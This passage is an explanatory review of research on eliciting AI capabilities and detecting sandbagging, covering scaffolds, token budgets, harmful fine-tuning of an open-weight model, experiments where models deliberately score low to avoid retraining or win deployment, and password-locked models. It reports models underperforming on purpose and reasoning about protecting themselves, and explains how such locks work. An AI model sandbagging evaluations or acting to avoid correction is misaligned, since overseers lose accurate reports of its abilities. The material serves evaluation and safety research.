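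Newer models tend to make better use of large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the main study levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed six benchmarks task by task. They found that later models could solve more tasks on all six, and on five they solved the tasks within their reach more consistently. A token budget large enough to test last year's model fairly may therefore be too small for this year's. In AISI's hacking tests, the token budget affected both how long a task models appeared able to complete and how fast they appeared to be improving.

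The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of extra effort. Newer models gained less than older ones from splitting a budget among ten separate attempts, probably because they more often succeeded in one long attempt. On software tasks, raising the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026).

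### Changing the scaffold

All of AISI's runs in the main study used one simple scaffold, in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, varied the scaffold while keeping the models and tasks the same. GAIA is a set of general-assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace compared the simple loop with a scaffold that splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and with another that writes a full plan before acting. Each of five models attempted each task three times.

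The largest difference was 28 percentage points. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the simple loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The three Claude models, listed from weakest to strongest, fitted that prediction on the easier tasks but not on the harder ones:

| Model | Gap between best and worst scaffold, easier level | Gap, harder level |
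|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

Better models therefore do not automatically close the elicitation gap. The size of the effect is less certain. These figures leave out runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures reduces the gap for Opus on the harder level from 28 points to 14. The simple loop also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it lacked a text editor, so the comparison mixes the effects of tools and structure. For GPT-5.5, the gap was only 4 points on the easier level and 6 on the harder one. Some of that may be noise, because random variation alone can create a gap between the best and worst of three scores.

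Other comparisons have found smaller effects. METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models, did better than METR's general-purpose scaffolds, and found no clear advantage. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, using two models. For each model, success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but one scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. A token budget that is large enough for one scaffold could therefore be too small for another.

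The kind of task may explain part of the disagreement. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with publicly downloadable weights, using both a minimal scaffold and a more elaborate one. On routine software repairs, the elaborate scaffold raised the weakest Qwen model's score by about 6 points and the strongest's by under 3. When rebuilding a whole program from scratch, only the newest models benefited consistently, and the strongest Qwen model gained almost 9 points.

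The extra structure seems to help by directing the model's effort. In one task, the strongest Qwen model had to recreate an existing program. With the minimal scaffold, it ran the original 133 times to see how it behaved, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. With an improved scaffold that Hu and colleagues built, it ran the original only 43 times and passed 68%. Some additions lowered scores. For example, compressing the record of earlier work lowered two strong models' scores by 4 to 5 points, probably by discarding details they needed later. AISI's context compaction may have lowered some scores in a similar way, although AISI's software used different settings.

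Average scores can also hide differences in which tasks each scaffold solves. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared a general scaffold with scaffolds designed for each model family. The specialised scaffold raised DeepSeek's success rate by 4.4 points and lowered GLM's by 6.8, with no clear effect for Claude, GPT or Qwen. Yet Qwen's results differed between the two scaffolds on 134 of 570 cases, with 75 solved only with one and 59 only with the other. A tester who used just the better scaffold would have missed those 59 cases, about 10% of the total, although chance accounts for some of the difference.

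When testers want an upper limit on danger, the best result on each task matters more than the average. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends measuring what an agent can do with enough resources to get around incidental failures. For example, a person might step in when the agent meets a broken website or a test meant to keep out bots. Testers can provide this help on a few important tasks, though it is impractical across hundreds.

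### Fine-tuning an open-weight model for harm

Prompts, tools and larger budgets leave the model itself unchanged, but people who download a model's weights can also train it. So before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

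They first used reinforcement learning to make a helpful-only version, which refused almost no requests. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols to which another model had added errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string.

The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. On one set of written questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version did better than human experts. The trained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It also scored lower than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be under its High threshold, on all of OpenAI's own biology tests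 except one, where it led by a point.

Training for hacking achieved little. Scores on the hardest puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the model failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It also made little use of the browser, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. None of the other methods the researchers tried, including imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, added more than four points.

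OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the trained model did not reach High in either area. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws, and their scaffolds were basic. They also did not try restoring the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

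METR reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five and partly addressed the sixth. OpenAI accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was wise.

The unfinished recommendation was to provide clear criteria for deciding that a model had reached High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. So outsiders can see how hard OpenAI tried to raise the scores, but they can't tell how close the model came to the thresholds.

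### Whose budget counts

Expensive elicitation can exaggerate practical danger. If a model can carry out an attack only after testers have spent more than any criminal would, its ordinary score may be a better guide to the risk. A score therefore needs a realistic budget attached, based on what a real misuser could spend or what the model itself could use while at work. Both amounts can be much larger than the budget of a routine test.

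Large token budgets are often cheap. In AISI's hacking tests, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, a tester would pay about $3,550 per model for five attempts at each of 71 tasks. An attacker may need only one success. AISI and its partner Irregular estimate the cost of one success by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $10 and one in twenty works, a success costs $200.

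The cost per success usually falls at first as the token budget grows, because very short attempts rarely work. It rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. Testers can use the budget with the lowest cost per success to see what an economical attacker might do, but higher budgets still matter if the attacker cares more about succeeding than about cost.

The risk of discovery, as well as money, can limit how many times an attacker tries. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their trained model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the hardest set at least once. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer could try that often, but someone attacking a live system would risk being caught. An attacker must also be able to recognise success. A hacker can run an attack and see whether it works, whereas a novice following a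 biological protocol may have no safe or quick way to check it. Allowing feedback and repeated attempts is therefore more realistic in hacking tests than in many biology tests.

Most criminals could not afford training on the scale of OpenAI's experiment, but a government or a large company could. Anyone who obtains the resulting weights can use them without paying for the training again. As prices fall, more people can also afford a given level of ability.

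A model acting against its operators could use the computing budget they had given it for ordinary work, and that budget may be very large. AISI cites a programming test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take a human engineer weeks. A developer that runs its own agents at that scale learns little about the danger they pose from a test that stops at 2 million tokens.

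### Why these comparisons cannot detect concealment

None of these measurements can show whether a model is concealing anything. A model may still be holding back some ability even if its score rises with a larger budget, and a flat score may mean that it is failing on purpose at every budget.

AISI found that newer models did worse than older ones on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, even though their average scores were higher. If a model does unexpectedly worse than its predecessor on a few tasks, that is therefore only weak evidence of sandbagging.

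The gpt-oss tests have the same limitation because they relied on reinforcement learning, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) points out that a model might resist this kind of training. Wallace and colleagues measured how much their training improved gpt-oss but did not test whether the model was resisting it.

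## Experiments that give models a reason to score low

When testers give a model a bigger budget or a better scaffold, they do not know whether it had a reason to hold back. Researchers can remove that uncertainty by giving it one. They test an ordinary model, tell it something that favours a low score, and run the test again. Because the first run showed what the model can do, a large fall in the second points to underperformance rather than a lack of skill.

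These experiments follow two designs. In an instructed experiment, researchers tell the model to do badly on some or all of the questions. A fall in the score shows that the model has the *ability* to sandbag. In a consequence experiment, researchers ask for good work, or leave effort unmentioned, and let the model learn that a high score will lead to a consequence such as retraining. A fall in the score comes closer to showing an *inclination* to sandbag, because nobody asked the model to do badly, although the researchers still chose the consequence and put it where the model would read it.

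Some prompts give a model both a reason to score low and an order to do so. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a prompt that warned a model it would be shut down if it seemed too competent, then told it to get as many answers wrong as possible. The order alone could explain a low score, so an experiment like this can show only that a model is able to score low on purpose.

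### Telling a model to fail

In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in which models are instructed to score low. They told models to give a wrong answer whenever a right one might help someone commit bioterrorism, build chemical weapons or carry out cybercrime. They tested the models on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that could be a step towards such harm. MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and CommonsenseQA served as harmless controls. The controls helped distinguish selective sandbagging, which would lower scores only on WMDP, from generally poor answers, which would lower scores on all three benchmarks.

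The models were selective, though not perfectly. GPT-4 Turbo lost 25.6 points on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Claude 3 Opus also lost 4 and 7 points on the two control benchmarks, so it got some harmless questions wrong as well. These figures appear in *AI Sandbagging w Inspect*, a small replication from 2026 that gave the same prompt to two newer models:

| Questions | Points lost by Claude Sonnet 5 | Points lost by GPT-5.4 Mini |
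|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 3 | more than 25 |
| WMDP chemistry | 31 | more than 25 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 7 | 8 |
| MMLU | little or none | 4 |
| CommonsenseQA | little or none | 1 |

Sonnet's small loss in biology is hard to interpret. It refused to answer more than half of the biology questions, and the replication excluded refusals from the scores, as van der Weij and colleagues had done. If Sonnet refused the questions that looked most dangerous, the remaining ones were those it had least reason to get wrong. GPT-5.4 Mini left only one WMDP question unanswered, so its results are easier to interpret. Refusals also delay recognition less, because a tester can see a refusal but may mistake a deliberately wrong answer for ignorance.

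An instructed experiment supplies the motive and describes which questions to fail, so it mostly tests whether the model can control its score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk assessment from Shanghai AI Laboratory, examines a finer kind of control. The researchers asked models to hit a series of target scores, spread evenly between 0% and 100%, on 200 MMLU questions. For the targets below a model's normal score, they calculated how far it missed on average:

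M = (|A₁ − t₁| + … + |Aₖ − tₖ|) / k

Here *t* is a target, *A* is the accuracy the model reached when aiming for it, and *k* is the number of targets. A model that normally scores 80% and ignores the targets would miss by around 40 points.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Average miss in points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.0% | 11.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.5% | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 90.5% | 13.4 |
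| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5% | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 86.0% | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.5% | 40.2 |

The researchers conclude that models that follow instructions better are easier to steer towards a low score. Their figures support this only loosely. Llama 3.1 70B follows instructions well by their own measure, yet it did worse than Qwen 2.5 7B, which they class as weak. Reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a great deal but made a smaller Qwen model less accurate at hitting its targets. The updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the conclusion without adding new sandbagging results.

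Even the best of these models missed its target score by 11 points on average. A model with that much error could not reliably score just below a threshold, but it could still stay under the threshold by targeting a much lower score.

A low score also doesn't prove that a model knew the right answers. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies a principle that psychologists use to detect faked impairments. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing will score about 25% by guessing. Someone who scores well below that must be recognising the right answers to avoid them. When told to underperform, the small models in this study drifted towards particular answer positions instead of scoring well below chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found similar behaviour in Llama-3-8B. A model that always picks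 option C will score about 25% whether or not it understands the questions. Such a model has followed the instruction to underperform, but more crudely than one that fails only the dangerous questions.

### Warning a model about a high score

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, brought the consequence design to wide attention with *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). The researchers gave a model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research. As the law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the set-up, they then asked it to answer multiplication questions as well as it could. In the files for the task, the model read that if it scored above 50%, its developers would not deploy it and would remove its mathematical knowledge. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model did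 worse with this warning than without it, and that it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

The researchers gave the model a reason to protect its mathematical knowledge by telling it to advance mathematics. The experiment therefore shows that a model can work out for itself that sandbagging would serve a goal, but it is weaker evidence of what a model without that goal would do.

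*Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) used a similar set-up with a better control. Each model found two files, one with the questions and one describing the test. In the control condition, the description warned that a *low* score would lead to the removal of abilities. In the second condition, a short warning said that a score above 50% would have the same result. Because both conditions contained a threat, reading something alarming could not by itself explain a difference between them. In a third condition, another AI model rewrote the warning up to ten times, checking after each attempt how far the score had fallen. The rewritten warnings made the threat more urgent and frightening.

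| Model | Test | Low score penalised | High score penalised, short warning | High score penalised, rewritten warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Arithmetic | 99.8% | 99.7% | 26.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | MMLU | 80.3% | 80.8% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | Arithmetic | 97.8% | 97.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | MMLU | 81.8% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Arithmetic | 98.2% | 93.8% | 8.3% |
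| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 73.5% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The short warning had almost no effect. The largest fall in score across three models and four tests was 4.4 points. This is the more useful result for judging whether models are inclined to sandbag, and it suggests that these three had little tendency to do so when they learned of a plain incentive.

The results from the rewritten warnings show how far a determined person could push these models, not how the models would react to an ordinary test, because the rewriting model was searching for whatever text lowered the score most. They are still strong evidence that a model can control its score. GPT-4o mini scored 4% in arithmetic, far below what guessing would give on these multiple-choice questions, so it must have been identifying the right answers and avoiding them.

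Chaudhary argues that the models were reasoning strategically and not simply obeying the warnings. To test this, he took 2,419 questions that GPT-4o mini or Llama had answered correctly in the control condition but wrongly after a rewritten warning. He replaced the reasoning that led to each wrong answer with the model's reasoning from the control condition. In 99.3% of cases, the reasoning he removed showed signs of sandbagging and the replacement restored the right answer. This is good evidence that the written reasoning affected the answers, but it can't show whether the models were being strategic or obedient, because reasoning that works out the correct answer would probably restore it in either case.

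The gap between what the models planned and what they did was larger on harder questions. On 78% of the MMLU questions that GPT-4o mini had answered correctly in the control condition, its reasoning showed signs of sandbagging but it still gave the right answer. In one example, it said it would choose $25,300 to protect itself, then submitted the correct figure, $23,000. The 78% may overstate how often the model planned to fail, because the classifier also counted reasoning that only showed awareness of the test. In arithmetic, where a model can fail just by picking another letter, the gap was only 4% to 8%.

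Finding a plan to fail in a model's reasoning does not show that its score is wrong, because the plan may not have affected the score. Such plans can also be easy to miss. In about a fifth of GPT-4o mini's failures on school mathematics problems, a search for suspicious words found nothing, and only an AI classifier detected signs of sandbagging.

### Giving a harmless test a dangerous label

In a real evaluation, a model might doubt a warning because testers could have invented it. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much that doubt matters in *Propensities Please*. They gave the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 ordinary data-analysis questions, either alone or with a note presenting each question as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. According to the note, the model had already answered ten questions correctly, and one more correct answer would lead its developers to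 remove abilities linked to sabotage.

The researchers then trained Kimi on about 220,000 tokens of invented documents that described the evaluation as real. This method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, makes a model treat made-up facts much like those it learned in its original training.

| Condition | Before training on the documents | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions alone | 0% sandbagged | 0% sandbagged |
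| Questions labelled as a dangerous-capability evaluation | 43% sandbagged | 96% sandbagged |

Haroen and colleagues counted an answer as sandbagging only if it was wrong and an AI judge reading the full record found that the model had failed on purpose. They also included only questions that the same version of the model had answered correctly without the label, so the percentages should contain few accidental mistakes.

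Before the training, Kimi doubted the label in its reasoning in about half of its attempts, and in those it almost always answered honestly. When it accepted the label, it nearly always sandbagged. After the training, it almost never expressed doubt. The effect was weaker but still large when the researchers changed the organisation, the label or both. Across six of these variants, sandbagging rose from 47% to 86%.

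Some of the increase may have come from higher stakes. Unlike the note alone, the invented documents explained that models which failed the evaluation lost the ability to run code and check their work, and that developers soon retired them. But doubt nearly disappeared, which suggests that belief caused much of the increase. The result is relevant to future models because developers publish what they do when a model crosses a threshold, and a model could learn this from its training data without anyone planting it.

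*Propensities Please* nevertheless does not cleanly test whether Kimi is inclined to sandbag. The researchers had given it a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) telling it to help as many users as possible, to underperform on dangerous-capability evaluations, and not to reveal that it was doing so. The 96% measures how reliably Kimi could carry out that order once it believed it was taking such an evaluation, not how often it would sandbag without the order.

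### The instruction-following objection

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, make this objection to much of the research on deceptive AI. They compare that research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers at first reported remarkable success, but closer study of the recordings showed that trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Similarly, a researcher who tells a model to answer wrongly and then reports that it did has not ruled out the simple explanation that models follow instructions.

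The objection applies most directly to van der Weij and colleagues, who either told or trained all their models to underperform. It applies less strongly to consequence experiments. If a model receives a request to do well alongside a document that penalises doing well, it has to infer which reflects what people want. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing whether models waver in the same way in harmless situations. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers between them, wavering over a shutdown warning would be weaker evidence of a wish to survive.

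For some risks, however, it doesn't matter whether the model was only obeying instructions. Van der Weij and colleagues were concerned about developers as well as models, since a company that wants to release a product quickly has an incentive to make it look safe. Such a company only needs a model that will fail when told to, and the instructed experiments show that such models exist. The experiments also weaken one argument for trusting a low score, that a model would be unable to underperform on dangerous questions alone. Summerfield and colleagues treat ability and inclination as separate parts of the danger and consider the combination the most worrying. They criticize researchers who show that a model is able to underperform and imply that it is also inclined to.

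On this view, the experiments that instructed models to sandbag are still evidence that they can, at least on short questions. *Propensities Please* is also evidence of this ability, and it adds that a model's belief about a test can determine whether it uses the ability. Chaudhary's short warnings were a fair test of whether models are inclined to sandbag, and he found almost no inclination, while his rewritten warnings mainly demonstrate ability. Apollo's 2024 experiment shows that a model can think of sandbagging by itself, but its inclination remains uncertain because the experiment gave it a goal.

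### Did o3 want to be deployed?

To show that a model is inclined to score low, an experiment must not order it to fail, assign it a goal that failing would serve, or give it good reason to think the user wants a low score. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* covers the last condition with a design rule that instructions should have a single clear interpretation. The case that comes closest to meeting all three conditions involves o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

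In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 a version of the arithmetic test without assigning it a mathematical goal, and it still underperformed. But the user first explained that the testers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, and the documentation then ruled out deployment if it scored above 50%. A cooperative model might have concluded that the user wanted it to stay below that threshold.

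In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues tried to remove this possible confusion without telling the model to do its best. In one version, they deleted the sentence about deployment, lengthened the documentation and marked the section on consequences as for developers only. In another, they showed the rule in a change log, with a comment that developers had removed it from the documentation so that models would not see it during tests. o3 stopped sandbagging in both versions, although the rule still applied. This fits better with o3 having misunderstood what the user wanted than with it trying to be deployed.

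Researchers from the OpenAI–Apollo study responded with further results, in which they had varied both the request and the consequence of a high score:

| Request | Consequence of scoring above 50% | Fall in o3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, with no mention of deployment | No deployment, and removal of arithmetic knowledge | 10.6 points |
| States that the test measures capability | The same | 9.9 points |
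| Also asks for maximum performance | No deployment | 5.1 points |
| Also asks for maximum performance | Removal of knowledge | 14.4 points |
| Seven different wordings | Unrelated, such as an update to a spreadsheet or a loss of points | None that was statistically significant |

The last row is the control that Summerfield and colleagues found missing elsewhere. If o3 had taken any 50% limit as a hint to score low, the unrelated consequences should have lowered its accuracy too. The first two rows show that it underperformed even when the request did not mention deployment, and Singh and colleagues accepted that this answered their objection to the deployment wording. The two results where the request was for maximum performance are also hard to explain as an attempt to please the user. But they are statistically weaker than the first result, and with so many combinations of request and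 consequence, one or two such results could have arisen by chance.

The two groups still disagree about how to interpret the edits that stopped the sandbagging. The OpenAI–Apollo researchers argue that some change to the prompt can nearly always make bad behaviour disappear, and that finding one does not prove the model was confused. Another experiment by Singh and colleagues partly supports this. They studied why Kimi K2.5 sometimes warned investors about a company whose product a government was using to watch an ethnic minority. Removing the ethical concerns cut the warning rate from 65% to 35%, and removing several other concerns as well cut it to about 3%. The behaviour had more than one cause, so an edit that changes several things at once may not show which one mattered.

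The OpenAI–Apollo researchers claim only that at least some of o3's underperformance came from seeking deployment. The controls support this explanation better than the alternative. The effect was modest, around 10 points in most of the clearer cases, but a drop of that size could make a model score below a threshold it had only just crossed.

There is less evidence that other models share this inclination. Haroen and colleagues tested 13 open-weight reasoning models in scenarios involving threats such as decommissioning or restrictions, and found none that reliably concealed unwanted behaviour when it suspected oversight without a prompt telling it to. Some behaved honestly, and others misbehaved openly even though they had recognised the test. The scenarios did not measure test scores, so the results don't rule out sandbagging, and the study did not include the strongest closed models.

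## Password-locked models and recovery by fine-tuning

The o3 experiments do not establish how often models hold back by choice. Testers who distrust a low score still need a way to recover any ability the model may be hiding, and fine-tuning is the main candidate. Researchers know of few natural cases of hidden ability, so they judge fine-tuning on password-locked models, which they create themselves and whose true ability they already know. They need to know the true ability because a rise from 20% to 50% after training is a full recovery if the model's limit is 50% but a poor one if its limit is 90%.

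### Building the lock

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced password-locked models in 2024. Each experiment uses a strong model and a weak one, and trains a third model to copy both. This third model learns to give the strong model's answers when the password is in the prompt and the weak model's answers when it is not. Greenblatt and colleagues write the training set as two parts joined together:

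D = {(x, y) : y ∼ π_weak(x)} ∪ {(p + x + p, y) : y ∼ π_strong(x)}

Here *x* is a problem, *y* is the answer the model learns to give, *p* is the password, and π_weak(x) and π_strong(x) are the weak and strong models' answers to the problem. The first part leaves out the password and pairs each problem with a weak answer. The second part puts the password before and after each problem and pairs it with a strong answer.

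The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" In 80% of the weak examples, the researchers added a different phrase, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model had to respond to the password and not to any odd sentence. They started the locked model from the same base model as the strong one, which ensured it could learn the strong answers. They also gave the weak model some practice on strong answers, because otherwise it often made no real attempt at the task.

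| Task | Problems | Locked model | Weak model it imitates | Demonstrations for unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Mathematics (the MATH benchmark) | 12,500 | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| Explaining a mistake in code | 3,726 | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Correct answers |

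For the code critiques, GPT-4 put a mistake into a working program and explained the mistake. A model's critique counted as correct if it was close enough in meaning to GPT-4's explanation.

To unlock a model, the researchers fine-tuned it on good answers to new problems, without the password, then tested it on other problems it had not seen. They mostly avoided fine-tuning on the strong model's answers, because a real tester would not know whose answers the locked model could copy most easily.

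The researchers also found that simple prompting did not unlock the models. On MATH, putting up to ten solved problems in the prompt did not raise the score. Two well-known jailbreaks and a paraphrase of the password also failed, and only text very close to the real password worked. But the researchers had made no special effort to make the models resist jailbreaks, and they advise against using these models to judge how well prompting works in general.

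### How many demonstrations it takes

On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden ability, while MMLU took a few hundred. In the talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, co-author Krasheninnikov (2024) attributes the difference to how much each example contains. A worked solution shows the model many good steps, while a multiple-choice answer is a single token. The model can also memorise short answers more easily without learning anything general.

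In the single-demonstration experiments, the researchers trained on the same example 256, 512 or 1,024 times and reported the result for whichever number gave the best average test score. This makes the results look slightly better than they would with a number fixed in advance, although an auditor who can grade answers could choose the number in the same way. Even with this repetition, each run took only about an hour on one GPU for models of this size.

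If fine-tuning worked as well on real sandbagging as on password-locked models, testers with good demonstrations could get an accurate result within hours of a misleading one. Greenblatt and colleagues ensured that their coding demonstrations were good by keeping only problems that GPT-4 could solve.

### The share of the hidden gap recovered

A simple measure makes results comparable across models and tasks:

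R = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

R is 0% if elicitation does not improve the locked model's score and 100% if elicitation raises it to the score the model gets with the password. Subtracting the locked score matters on tests such as MMLU, where the locked model already answered 35% of questions correctly.

MATH provides a worked example. The locked model solved 3% of the problems without the password. It solved about 45% or 46% with the password, and about the same after fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations. Even if the fine-tuned score was at the bottom of that range and the password score at the top,

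R = (0.45 − 0.03) / (0.46 − 0.03) = 0.42 / 0.43 ≈ 98%

R can exceed 100% if fine-tuning teaches the model something new, or by chance. It is unreliable when the hidden gap is small, because a difference of one or two points in the score then changes R a lot. Testers cannot calculate R for a model they only suspect of sandbagging, because they have no password score.

Later work has produced similar figures on larger models. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, used grade-school science questions to lock eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap on average, depending on the model. The gaps were 77 to 98 percentage points, so small errors in the scores could not have produced this result.

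### Training on one kind of problem to unlock another

Testers may lack demonstrations for the tasks that worry them. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore fine-tuned locked models on one kind of problem and tested them on others. On MATH, demonstrations from any one of algebra, geometry or number problems worked as well as demonstrations from all three. Training on one subject area of MMLU also unlocked the others, though how well it worked depended on the subject. When the researchers locked a single model on both code and mathematics, demonstrations of one raised its score on the other.

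They then gave each kind of problem its own password. Training on one kind still unlocked the others about as well as before, even though the model could have learned a separate lock for each. The researchers suggest that the model learns to answer correctly in general more easily than it learns to answer correctly only in, say, biology.

Some of these separate locks were weak from the start. When each difficulty level in MATH had its own password, the model still solved 31% of problems without one, compared with 4% under a single password. It probably could not tell the levels apart well enough to apply the right rule, so this version provides little evidence about recovering a well-hidden ability. The result for code and mathematics is stronger evidence, because that model scored only 5% without a password.

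Evaluators could use these findings to test for dangerous abilities without dangerous examples, but only if the model also underperforms on the harmless training problems, as the locked models did in the main experiments.

Locking also generalized to problems outside its training data. A model whose locking data left out one category still performed poorly on that category without the password, and unlocking that category took about as many demonstrations as usual. A model can therefore underperform on problems that nobody specifically trained it to fail.

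### When demonstrations are poor or missing

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong. The locked models ended up doing better than Llama 7B, probably because they could not copy all of its mistakes. But they often stayed far below their scores with the password, no matter how many of Llama 7B's answers they were trained on.

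This weakens a method that developers have used. In its 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude to draw out its abilities in hacking and in biological and other weapons. If Claude 3 was much more capable than the earlier model, this training might have left some of its additional ability hidden.

Good demonstrations can also be hard for the model to copy. On code critiques, fine-tuning on the reference explanations never brought a locked model up to the score it reached with the password. Fine-tuning on the strong model's critiques nearly closed the gap, probably because they were better than the reference explanations and easier for the locked model to imitate. Researchers have since studied the harder case in which every available supervisor is weaker than the model.

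If testers can recognise a good answer but can't produce one, they can use reinforcement learning. The researchers tried several forms of it. In expert iteration, the model attempts 640 problems, the researchers fine-tune it on the 64 best attempts, and the cycle repeats 50 times. This uses 32,000 attempts in total, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses a handful of demonstrations. In iterated direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model makes two attempts at each problem and learns to prefer the better one.

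Both methods recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and code critiques, provided that the weak model was good enough to succeed occasionally. They did worse on MATH when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there was rarely a correct solution to reinforce. In the extreme case, the researchers trained the locked model to produce random text when the password was absent, which left essentially no correct answers for reinforcement learning to reward.

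Fine-tuning on 16 answers of middling quality before starting reinforcement learning often led to a high score in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone. The examples only had to make some good attempts more likely, not show the model's full ability. A few mediocre demonstrations may therefore be worth collecting, even though fine-tuning on them alone would not be enough to recover that ability.

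### A harder lock

The password-locked models were not built to withstand a determined tester. *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, added a type built to do so, called a circuit-broken model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes how to make one. Researchers first train an ordinary password lock, then retrain the model so that, whenever the password is missing, several middle layers push its internal activity away from its usual pattern. The model learns to give a bad answer, and the second stage also disrupts the processing that comes before that answer.

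Hofstätter and colleagues tried to recover hidden abilities with prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, usually by adding a fixed pattern. According to Le and colleagues' summary, prompting and fine-tuning could recover the abilities but steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended relying on fine-tuning.

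Later tests of the same locked Mistral models complicate this advice. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared several methods on them. Half of the models came from a base version of Mistral, and half from a version trained to follow instructions. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly after elicitation:

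| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
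| Training adjustments to selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

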